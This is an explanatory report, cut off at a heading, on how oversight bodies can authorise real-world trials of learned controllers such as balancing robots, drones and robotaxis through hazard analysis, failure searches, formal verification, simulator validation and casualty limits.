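# Authorising Tests of Learned Controllers Whose Safe Limits Are Unknown

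## Why a learned controller's safe limits are unknown before testing

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Cruise control, for example, measures a car's speed and adjusts the throttle. Engineers used to write nearly all controllers by hand, starting from equations that describe the machine. For many cars, drones and robots, they now train them instead. A *learned controller* is a control program whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. Software agents, which operate computer systems by issuing commands and reading the results, also fit this definition.

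Nobody can list in advance all the conditions in which a learned controller stays safe. Some of these conditions can be found only through a *trial*, a test outside simulation in which the controller acts on real equipment or real computer systems. Trials can injure people who never agreed to take part. An *oversight body*, meaning whoever can permit, restrict or stop a trial, has to decide while the limits are still unknown.

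### The control loop

Every controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the situation, the controller computes a command, the machine carries it out, the surroundings respond, and the sensors measure again. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this as two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

uₖ = π(xₖ, rₖ)

Here x is the state (such as a robot's tilt and how fast it is growing), u is the command, w is a disturbance such as a gust or a bump, r is the target, and k counts the time steps. The function π is the controller, and f describes how everything else responds. A safety requirement takes the form g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 and must hold at every step. For a balancing robot, g could be the tilt minus the largest tilt at which the body still clears the floor.

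An engineer who designs from equations begins with a model of f. This approach yields guarantees for known operating conditions (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). In robust control, for instance, the engineer sets a bound on disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and proves that a single fixed controller keeps the system stable for every disturbance within that bound. The method works mainly for linear systems. If the real gusts exceed the bound, the proof no longer applies, but everyone can see what the bound is.

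In training, by contrast, a computer adjusts the numbers inside π, often thousands or millions of them in a neural network, until the commands score well on recorded examples or in repeated attempts at the task. The controller's safe limits can't be read from those numbers. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error without a model of f, Schoellig and colleagues list the safety guarantees as "none intrinsic". With a hybrid method, a developer can learn a model of f from data, bound the model's error and use those bounds to prove stability, provided the assumptions behind them hold. An oversight body would benefit from asking early which kind of controller it is reviewing.

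Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that vehicles often use neural networks for sensing and more traditional software to plan the manoeuvre. The network's errors can still make the vehicle unsafe. If it misses a cyclist, the vehicle won't brake for them, even if the braking software is flawless.

### Declared domain and true envelope

The *operating envelope* is the set of states and conditions in which the controlled system stays safe. It exists whether or not anyone has measured it. Its edge is the *failure boundary*, beyond which the controller can no longer keep the system safe. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) defines the safe operating region in a way that suits testing well, as a set of scenarios in which the controller meets its safety constraints. Each scenario pairs a starting state with a disturbance.

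The *operational design domain* is the developer's declaration of the conditions (place, speed, weather, traffic) in which the system is intended to work. The term comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended it to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026).

Suppose a two-wheeled balancing robot recovers when a push tilts it by 10 degrees but falls when a push tilts it by 25. Its developer has tested only the 10-degree push, yet declares the robot fit for level indoor floors and tilts of up to 30 degrees. The failure boundary lies somewhere between 10 and 25 degrees, and tilts between that boundary and 30 degrees are inside the declared domain but outside the envelope in which the robot can recover. A test at 25 degrees would therefore comply with the declaration and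 still end in a fall. The boundary can also depend on conditions other than tilt, such as the floor surface, so the same robot might recover from 15 degrees on carpet but fall from 15 degrees on wet tile.

Physics sets part of the limit, and an engineer can often work that part out on paper. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) includes a learned controller that balances a pendulum upright. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is half a metre long, and its motor can exert at most 0.7 newton-metres. The motor is therefore too weak to hold the pendulum beyond a lean of about 72 degrees, and a pendulum at rest past that angle falls whatever the controller commands. The controller may also fail at much smaller angles. Because the network is tiny (two layers of 32 units) and the equations are exact, an engineer can mathematically certify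 a region from which the pendulum recovers. The equations for a real machine are approximate, and Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues warn in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) that a safe region estimated from a model can contain states from which the real system fails.

The same mismatch appeared on the road on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles. It records that Waymo began the same day to exclude conditions with a raised risk of such floods from its approved scope of operation. This first remedy brought the declared scope closer to the car's safe limits. The filing gives no cause, so it doesn't establish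 that training was at fault.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that better-written declarations would be only a partial solution. People describe a domain in terms of roads and weather, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and conditions that make driving hard for a human, such as fog, may not be the ones that cause the network to fail. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the network to find its actual domain, but are unsure how feasible this is. A result in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) supports their argument. A camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft performed well under changes in cloud cover but failed on images with well-lit runway markings, which few people drafting a declaration would have thought to exclude. A deeper difficulty, according to *Unifying Runtime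 Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), is that developers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the domain in full.

### Why nobody knows where the boundary lies

A learned controller's training data may not cover all the conditions it could meet. The robot's developer may never have recorded a tilt beyond 12 degrees, and a road vehicle can meet far too many conditions to cover. Rueß and Burton describe using n yes-or-no features to divide these conditions into 2ⁿ cells and sampling from each, but thirty features give more than a billion cells. Checking the dataset is not enough, because training may fail to learn a condition that the data include. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes such failures from gaps in the data, and gives the example of a traffic sign that a detector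 never learns to detect because of how its developers tuned the training.

**Simulators that differ from reality.** Developers fill many of these gaps with simulated experience, but its value as evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists differences such as treating flexible parts as rigid, simplifying friction and contact, and reducing people to predefined motions. Simulators also rarely model batteries. Motor torque depends on voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages, so a robot that recovers from an 18-degree tilt in simulation may lack the torque to do so on a half-empty battery. Training can make the problem worse because a controller can earn high scores by exploiting the simulator's errors. The definition of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated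 assembly task that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

A controller that is safe at 10 degrees and at 12 may not be safe at 11, because a tiny change in the starting state can greatly change what happens next. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained controllers with three learning methods on seven simulated tasks, then disturbed the starting state very slightly. In a walking task, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees made the walker's path diverge significantly after 50 time steps, and total scores varied widely. In the simplest tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three methods produced controllers that brought the disturbed path back to the original one. A diverging path also does not necessarily mean a fall. But for complicated machines,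 passing a few tests is weak evidence that the controller is safe at the points in between.

Other drivers may treat an automated car differently from a human-driven one. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the others, and the difference remained when they matched the speeds. But gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous, were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars (9.1 against 14.4 per cent). A controller tested only against data on ordinary traffic would therefore meet a different mix of situations once it was driving on the road.

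It is unclear why drivers do this. They may be exploiting a car that always yields, or correctly judging that it brakes reliably. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites a dissenting view that what matters is how much drivers trust the technology, whatever the car does. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a finding that drivers changed their behaviour only when they could recognise the automated car by sight. If either is right, new paint or bad press could shift the failure boundary without any change to the software.

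Developers often retrain or otherwise update learned controllers, and each change can alter the safe limits. Waymo's cars had long had features to prevent them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what others will do. Some cars running it stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behaviour appeared only with that release. The filing does not mention retraining, but tests of the earlier version could not have revealed the fault. No collision occurred, and Waymo finished updating the 3,067 affected vehicles in November.

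In January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, for a different reason. The car had stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on, and the assistant answered no. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, but it suggests that a supervised system's safe limits depend on its supervisors as well as its software.

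### Evidence that requires permission

An oversight body therefore faces a circular problem, because it wants evidence before it permits trials, but part of that evidence comes only from trials it has permitted. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the same problem at the scale of full deployment, where only deployment can resolve the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Machine learning makes the problem harder because, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) observes, it rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, so assurance depends more on evidence from operation.

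Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 billion miles of simulation, built on 100 million miles of recorded road data, and 10 million miles of real test driving. A kind of event that happens at random about once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the test drives. If there are two hundred kinds of event that rare, a deployed fleet will meet one of them every 500,000 miles on average, and some will be kinds that neither the recordings nor the tests contained.

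They propose starting with a reasonable expectation of safety, backed by as much testing and engineering discipline as is practicable, and committing the developer to watch for near misses and correct their causes. This is probably the only workable approach for a product on public roads, though it exposes other road users to the remaining uncertainty while data are collected. Berkenkamp and colleagues offer a more cautious method, which enlarges the known safe region through experiments that stay inside it with high probability. It depends on the model's errors being well behaved, and they demonstrated it only in simulation.

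The probability of harm may be known, leaving only the outcome of the next attempt uncertain, or the probability itself may be in doubt. Rueß and Burton use the standard terms *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from inherently random effects, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and is the only kind that further information can reduce. Suppose two balancing robots each have an estimated one-in-a-thousand chance of falling after a push. The first has fallen 100 times in 100,000 pushes, which puts its true rate at roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per thousand. The estimate for the second comes from a simulator that uses an unmeasured value for floor friction, and its true rate could be one in ten. The two robots require different judgments even though their estimates are equal. The authorising body has to decide whether the first robot's known risk is acceptable, and how much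 harm a trial of the second could do if its estimate is badly wrong.

### Who decides, and who is exposed

Which body decides depends on the machine and the place. Road and aviation authorities control access to public roads and airspace. Product regulators can keep a device off the market or have it recalled. Ethics boards review research on people, and military test safety boards review hazardous tests by the armed forces. Some similar agencies cannot stop a trial. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, examines the school-bus incidents but can only issue recommendations. The decision affects three other groups. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the trial and answers for it. A *participant*, such as a safety driver or a passenger, knowingly takes part and can at least in principle consent. A *bystander* is anyone who has not agreed to take part but may be harmed. If a company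 held a trial on that street in Austin, the pupils boarding the bus would be bystanders.

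## What can be established before the first trial

Before a learned controller moves a real machine, engineers can analyse how it might cause harm, search for its failures in simulation, prove some of its properties mathematically and run it on a test bench. This work exposes nobody to the moving machine, so an oversight body can ask for it with the first application. The body also needs to know which questions each kind of evidence leaves unanswered.

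### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm even if none of its parts break. It suits learned controllers because a neural network can run exactly as built and still steer two aircraft into each other.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-controlled lead aircraft. They did the analysis before the system was built, so its results could still change the design.

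The analysis began with five unacceptable losses, including injury, damage to the aircraft and failure to achieve the mission. It then listed six hazards that could lead to those losses, such as flying too close to another aircraft or leaving the permitted airspace. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as that the aircraft shall keep its minimum separation or shall stay in the permitted airspace.

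Next they drew a diagram of who sends commands and information to whom. It includes the ground station, the pilots, the network, a safety filter that corrects the network's commands, and a switch that can hand control to a safety pilot. STPA then asks whether each command could be unsafe in four ways: if the controller gives it, if the controller fails to give it, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or too short a time. A command that fails one of these checks is an *unsafe control action*. For the network's own output, Hobbs and colleagues found these:

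| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives a command that would create a hazard, such as loss of separation | Training did not take the safety constraints into account | Penalise violations during training, use a safety filter during training, or both |
| The network gives no command | A fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
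| The command comes too early or too late | The network has fallen out of step with the aircraft | Synchronise the components, for example to one clock |
| The network sends no data to the recorder | A design flaw or too little computing time | Check the timing on the real hardware and alert the crew if recording fails |

The exercise changed the design by showing that the crew and the automatic systems needed more feedback from each other, and that something had to check the wingman's distance from the lead aircraft and from the edge of the test area before the network took over.

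STPA produces requirements, and further work has to show that the system meets them. Penalties in training discourage dangerous commands but don't rule them out. The default value also needs scrutiny, since a command to fly straight may be harmless in an empty sky but dangerous in a turning formation. Hobbs and colleagues say their requirements are at an early research stage.

They also assume that the pilots or ground crew will notice if conditions differ from those foreseen. That seems reasonable for bad weather or an intruding aircraft, but more doubtful for conditions that cause problems only for the network. As Ryan and McDermid pointed out, such conditions may look normal to a person.

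### Searching for failures in simulation

Once the engineers know which hazards matter, they can look for them in a simulator. The simplest way is random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation). They draw starting states and disturbances at random, according to how often each should occur in reality, and count the failures. This gives a fair picture of ordinary conditions if those frequencies and the simulator are right. But *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) notes that the points between the samples remain untested.

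Random sampling is also slow to find rare failures. Suppose a severe gust occurs in one drone flight in 10,000 and causes a crash one time in 20. The engineer would need 200,000 simulated flights, on average, to see one crash. *Importance sampling* speeds this up. The engineer puts the gust into half the flights, then weights each resulting crash by the gust's real probability divided by its simulated probability, here 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 2,000 flights crash, all of them in severe gusts, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000, or five in a million. But the engineer has to know beforehand that severe gusts are worth simulating more often.

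*Adaptive stress testing* leaves that discovery to a second program, which learns by trial and error to make the controller fail. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, and it looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If the disturbances are independent, this means maximising

p(w₀) × p(w₁) × … × p(w_T)

over all sequences that end in failure, where p(wₖ) is the probability of the disturbance at step k. Without the probabilities, the program could simply invent a storm that no aircraft would survive.

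*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how a validation team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The team used the method to search simulated encounters between two and three aircraft for the likeliest near mid-air collisions. It also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and reported the results to the developers. Researchers later adapted the method for cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a deep-learning version found likelier failures than an older search technique, and did so more efficiently. The simulations used simplified pedestrians, and the paper left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to future work.

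To set the limits of a trial, an oversight body needs an estimate of the failure boundary, which a list of failures doesn't provide. The boundary is easy to estimate if only one condition varies. The balancing robot from the previous section recovers from a 10-degree push and falls from a 25-degree one, so the engineer can simulate a push halfway between, keep the half of the range where the outcome changes, and repeat. Four runs narrow the gap from 15 degrees to just under one. But this method assumes that there is only one change from safe to unsafe, and the number of runs grows quickly once the floor, the battery and the load vary too.

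In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) use an evolutionary search to find the hazard boundary. The search favours test cases close to the boundary and varies them to produce the next generation. To make the search manageable, Sharifi and colleagues split it between two populations, one of driving situations and one of behaviours of the learned component, and judge them in combination.

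The combination of error and situation matters because an error is dangerous only in some situations. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian, which is harmless because the car stops anyway. The boundary between safe and unsafe is also probabilistic, because simulated pedestrians can move at random and the same test may end differently when repeated.

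Sharifi measured success by counting *distinct boundary solutions*, meaning test cases that are close enough to the boundary and different enough from one another. Sharifi compared the new method with random search and an ordinary genetic algorithm, using closeness thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.15 and distinctness thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The new method beat the genetic algorithm on effectiveness and efficiency. An oversight body should ask for such thresholds, because counting cases far from the boundary, or counting near-duplicates separately, can make a search appear more productive.

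Finding no failures is harder to interpret, because the controller may be safe or the search may have been poor. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes, neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability give guarantees, because they may not cover every scenario. One easy way to check the search is to plant a known fault in a copy of the controller and see whether the search finds it. The test cases should also be separate from the training data, as the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* requires. If a developer retrains the controller on the failures from one search, only a new search can show whether the controller improved beyond those cases.

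### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification covers the inputs between the samples. The engineer calculates limits on what the network can output for any input in a given region.

Suppose a very small network has two neurons and computes a motor command u from a tilt x:

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 4)

The engineer wants to prove that the command u never exceeds 5 for any tilt x from 0 to 10 degrees. Bounding each neuron separately gives an output between 0 and 10 for the first and between 0 and 6 for the second, so u, the first output minus the second, must lie between −6 and 10. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The engineer therefore splits the range at 4 degrees. Up to 4 degrees, the second neuron outputs zero, so u = x, which is at most 4. Above 4 degrees, u = x − (x − 4) = 4. The command therefore never exceeds 4 anywhere in the range, which proves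 the property.

Many current verifiers pass linear bounds through the network and split the problem into subproblems whenever the bounds are too loose, a procedure called branch and bound. In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with each neuron.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks score the possible manoeuvres using five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft. An engineer can try to prove, for instance, that a network never prefers "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers every encounter in the chosen region. It doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how they move after the advice.

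With about 13,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), these networks are now small by the standards of the field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report test problems ranging from control networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. A problem's inclusion doesn't mean that any verifier solved it. For the image classifier, verifiers try to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph can change its label. Proof that they can't is little evidence of how the classifier will perform in fog.

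A controller needs a stronger proof, because each command affects the next measurement. *Reachability analysis* accounts for this feedback. The engineer starts with a box that contains all permitted starting states, calculates another that is certain to contain every state the system could be in one time step later, and repeats the calculation. If no box touches an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe for that number of steps. The boxes also contain states that the system can't reach, and this excess can build up, so the result is inconclusive if a box touches an unsafe state.

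In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tested a new tool on 12 such problems from a 2025 competition. The systems have 2 to 12 state dimensions (numbers that describe the system's state), and the calculations run for 10 to 50 time steps. The safety specification appears to hold in eight of the problems, and the tool proved it in six of those. None of the six had more than six dimensions. An adaptive cruise control problem with six dimensions took half a second, while a navigation problem with four took more than 14 minutes. None of the six tools compared solved a 12-dimensional quadrotor problem or a four-dimensional spacecraft docking problem. The number of dimensions is therefore only a rough guide to whether a proof is feasible. More generally, the most precise reachability methods scale poorly, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback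 Systems* (2026).

Evans and Armellin replace the boxes with polynomials, which can follow curved paths more closely. For a polynomial of degree n in one variable, the error over a region of radius r is at most C·rⁿ⁺¹, where C depends on how sharply the function bends. Halving the radius cuts this bound by a factor of at least 2ⁿ⁺¹, or 64 for degree five. Their program keeps splitting the region until the polynomials are accurate enough. They apply it to two spacecraft problems, including a transfer from Earth to Mars. The method requires smooth motion and a smooth controller, so it would not directly suit a robot whose feet strike the floor.

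All of these proofs are about a model of the machine. One quadrotor problem in the 2026 competition replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them. Another problem, for a taxiing aircraft, replaces the camera with a network that generates images from two position variables and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so a proof covers only the images that this network can produce. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that cases very close to a limit can change from pass to fail depending on such details. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the machine needs.

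Formal verification is harder for the large general-purpose models behind many software agents. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) says that verifying these models is very hard because of their size and the difficulty of specifying their correct behaviour. It recommends concentrating proofs on smaller components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. An oversight body could reasonably ask for a proof about a simple backup controller while accepting that nobody can supply one for a large model.

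### Bench tests and closed courses

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the learned controller runs on the computer that will go into the vehicle. A simulator supplies the sensor signals and responds to the commands, while the vehicle stays still. This exposes faults that an ordinary simulation can hide. For example, an ordinary simulation can pause until the controller finishes a calculation, but a real robot would keep falling during the delay. Suppose the balancing robot needs a command every 10 milliseconds, and its controller takes 7 milliseconds on the developer's workstation but 12 on the robot's own chip. The robot will balance in the ordinary simulation, but the hardware-in-the-loop test will show that the controller misses every deadline.

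In a bench test, engineers can delay a message, disconnect a sensor or send a speed in feet per second where the receiver expects knots. Hobbs and colleagues include this unit mismatch in their analysis. A passed bench test is good evidence about timing and connections but weaker evidence about the vehicle's motion, because that motion is still simulated.

On a closed track or flight range, the operator can run the real vehicle while keeping outsiders away. A run with the learned controller in command is already a trial and needs permission, because it could injure a safety driver or pilot. But a human or a simple scripted program can control the vehicle first. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight test in which the crew would check the safety filter on some flights with a scripted controller in place of the network.

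The lead aircraft could also be simulated. The wingman would receive position signals for the simulated aircraft, so a mistake in joining the formation would not cause a collision. Carmakers can do something similar by adding a virtual pedestrian to a car's sensor data. These substitutes omit some of the real difficulties, though. A simulated lead aircraft produces no turbulent jet wash, which Hobbs and colleagues list as a possible cause of lost control.

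### Testing the simulator

Most of the evidence so far depends on a simulator or a mathematical model, so the operator also needs to test that simulator or model by predicting the result of a real run, carrying out the run and comparing the result with the prediction. The run must be one the operator can already make safely, such as a flight under human control or a gentle push to a robot on a tether.

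Before looking at the result, the operator should write down how large an error is permissible. Otherwise it is tempting to call whatever error appears acceptable. The limit should follow from the safety margin. Suppose that in the planned trial the simulator predicts a peak tilt of 14 degrees, and the robot hits the floor at 18. An error of 4 degrees would use up the whole margin, so the operator permits 2. The simulator then predicts peaks for three gentler pushes:

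| Push | Predicted peak tilt | Measured peak tilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full battery, carpet | 8.0° | 8.5° | 0.5° |
| Full battery, tile | 8.5° | 9.6° | 1.1° |
| Half-empty battery, tile | 8.5° | 11.2° | 2.7° |

The simulator has failed because the error in one run exceeds the limit, although the average error of about 1.4 degrees is within it. The operator can add a better battery model or restrict the trial to full batteries. If the operator changes the model, they must check its predictions against new runs, since a model adjusted to fit these three results will reproduce them.

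A controller constantly corrects the machine's motion, which can hide errors in the simulator. The operator can reveal these errors by feeding the recorded commands from a real run into the simulator, without letting the controller react, and comparing the simulated motion with the recorded motion. For an unstable machine such as a balancing robot, this comparison works only over short periods, because even a good simulator will soon drift from the recording.

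A simulator that passes has been validated only for conditions like those of the test runs. The gentle pushes provide little evidence of its accuracy at 25 degrees, where a search for the failure boundary depends most on that accuracy. The operator should therefore treat a simulated boundary as an estimate and plan the first trial well inside it.

General knowledge about simulators cannot replace these measurements either. Aljalbout and colleagues list common simulator errors, which helps an operator decide what to check, but the size of each error depends on the machine. In aviation, engineers can fit a simulator to recordings of ordinary flights, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a business-jet model built from flight data. Such a model describes how the aircraft responds to commands, but engineers cannot know how far a flight under the learned controller will differ from its simulation until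 the controller flies. Hobbs and colleagues therefore include validating simulation data in all five objectives of their test.

### A safety case for one trial

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines one for systems that continue to learn while they operate. Its top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and it defines "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. The claims below that are that the system is in a safe configuration, that it can change its own behaviour safely, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. Bragg and Habli leave the supporting evidence to later work.

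An operator seeking permission for a trial can make a much narrower claim. It can switch off learning during the trial, so it does not have to argue that the controller changes itself safely. It can also restrict the conditions. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, limit their analysis to two aircraft flying planned manoeuvres between fixed altitudes, in daylight and good visibility, with a safety pilot on board. They describe this as a subset of what an operational system would require.

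A safety case for a finished product has to show that dangerous failures will be rare wherever customers use it, but a trial may be acceptable even if failure is quite likely, provided that it injures nobody. The balancing robot, for example, can fall over in an empty room. The operator mainly has to prove that the room is empty and that the robot can't leave it, which is much easier than proving that the robot won't fall. A car that fails on a public road could injure someone, so the case for testing it there has to rely more on evidence about the controller.

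A first application should therefore contain:

- the exact version of the controller and the trial conditions, in terms that an inspector can measure (floor surface, battery charge and size of push, for example);
- the hazard analysis, with the evidence for each requirement and a list of any requirements that the system does not yet meet;
- the results of the failure search, including the number of runs, the search method, the failures found and the distance between the trial conditions and the estimated boundary;
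- any formal proofs, with the model and assumptions behind them;
- the results of the bench tests and of the simulator's comparison with real runs;
- the simulator's predictions for the trial itself, with the permitted errors;
- the conditions that none of this evidence covers, and what will prevent injury if the controller fails in them.

The permission should apply only to the version in the application. If the developer retrains or updates the controller, the operator should have to show which evidence still holds and gather the rest again, because an update can introduce new faults, as one did in how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

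## Limiting the harm a physical trial can do to outsiders

The reasoning for letting the balancing robot fall over in an empty room also applies to other machines. If nobody knows how likely a learned controller is to fail, the authorising body can assume that it will fail during the trial, and permit the trial only if that failure would do little harm. The decision then depends mainly on things an inspector can check beforehand, such as the machine's weight, the charge in its battery and the number of people nearby.

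### Expected casualties

For a machine that could crash among people, the basic calculation is:

E = p × A × D

E is the expected number of casualties (people killed or seriously injured) per flight, and p is the probability of a crash. A is the *casualty area*, the area around the point of impact in which anyone would become a casualty. D is the population density.

Suppose an operator wants to fly a drone with a casualty area of 10 square metres, or 0.00001 square kilometres, and the oversight body allows at most 0.0001 expected casualties per flight. If the body assumes that the drone will certainly crash, the population density below can be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.00001, or 10 people per square kilometre, so the drone can fly over thinly populated farmland. If the body instead accepts the operator's claim that only one flight in 1,000 will end in a crash, the same ceiling allows 10,000 people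 per square kilometre, a density found in cities.

The drone and the ceiling are the same in both cases, so the claim about p accounts for the whole difference. If the true probability is one in ten, a flight over the city has 0.01 expected casualties, a hundred times the ceiling. Supporting the claim would take thousands of flights in comparable conditions, which an operator applying for a first trial can't have made. The farmland permit can't contain this error, because p can't exceed 1, but its other two numbers can still be wrong. For example, a running race across the fields would raise D for an hour.

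The expected number of casualties also does not show how the harm is distributed. A one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty and a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred casualties both give an expected 0.0001 casualties. The figure also does not show whether the same few people live under every flight path and so bear all the risk.

### The US limits for rocket launches

American launch rules deal with both problems by setting several limits at once. They don't apply to ordinary drones or cars, but an oversight body could borrow their structure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, in Part 450 of title 14, set these limits for each launch, as the text stood on 13 August 2026:

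| Who or what is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, apart from people in aircraft and neighbouring workers | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Neighbouring workers as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one neighbouring worker | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being hit by dangerous debris |
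| Critical assets | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their function (1 in 10,000 for critical payloads) |

The neighbouring workers are people with essential tasks at the same or an adjacent launch site. Their looser limits raise a moral question about consent, which a later section discusses.

The individual limit can be stricter than the collective one. Suppose the drone is certain to crash and equally likely to come down anywhere in one square kilometre where ten people live. The expected number of casualties is 0.0001, which meets the collective limit. But each person has a one-in-100,000 chance of being hit, ten times the individual limit. To meet both limits at that density, the possible crash sites would have to be spread over 10 square kilometres.

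A further rule comes closest to assuming failure because it uses *conditional expected casualties*, the number expected if a given failure happens. For the drone, this number is A × D. An operator can satisfy the rule by keeping it to 0.001 or less for every reasonably foreseeable failure in every significant period of flight. Otherwise, the operator needs either a system that ends a dangerous flight or enough demonstrated reliability to satisfy the regulator. The drone would meet the 0.001 limit over areas with up to 100 people per square kilometre. Over the city the number would be 0.1, so the operator would need one of the alternatives even if the claimed crash rate were correct. Because a new learned controller has no flight record, the only practical option would be the system that ends the flight.

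### Ways to reduce the harm

An operator can lower D by choosing where and when to run the trial. A drone can fly over fields, and a car can use the roads of a business park on a Sunday. In a cleared zone, D is zero only while fences or guards keep everyone out, including walkers who don't know about the trial.

Lower speed and mass make an impact less severe. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving the mass halves the energy and halving the speed quarters it. A car held to 20 km/h has one-ninth of the energy it has at 60 km/h. The speed limit should be enforced by something the learned controller can't override, such as a governor on the motor.

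Stored energy limits how far a runaway machine can go. A drone with enough charge for two minutes at 15 metres per second can travel at most 1.8 kilometres in still air, whatever its controller commands. The Code of Federal Regulations allows this approach for rockets under the name *physical containment*. The operator must show that the vehicle lacks the energy to carry any hazard outside a defined area, and must clear that area of the public.

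Twenty drones have twenty times the expected casualties of one. If they all run the same controller, they may also all fail at about the same time. A shared fault doesn't change the expected number of casualties, but it concentrates the harm in one event that could overwhelm the emergency services. A road authority can cap the number of cars for this reason, as California's has done. Expected casualties also add up over repeated flights, so 1,000 flights with 0.0001 each have a total of 0.1. A permit therefore needs a limit on expected casualties for the whole trial as well as for each flight.

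Two other measures act during the trial. A *geofence* is a virtual boundary that software compares with the machine's measured position. *Flight termination* ends a flight deliberately, for example by cutting the motors or releasing a parachute. A permit that relies on either measure again depends on equipment working when needed, so the oversight body should ask what happens if that equipment fails.

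### When the kill switch fails

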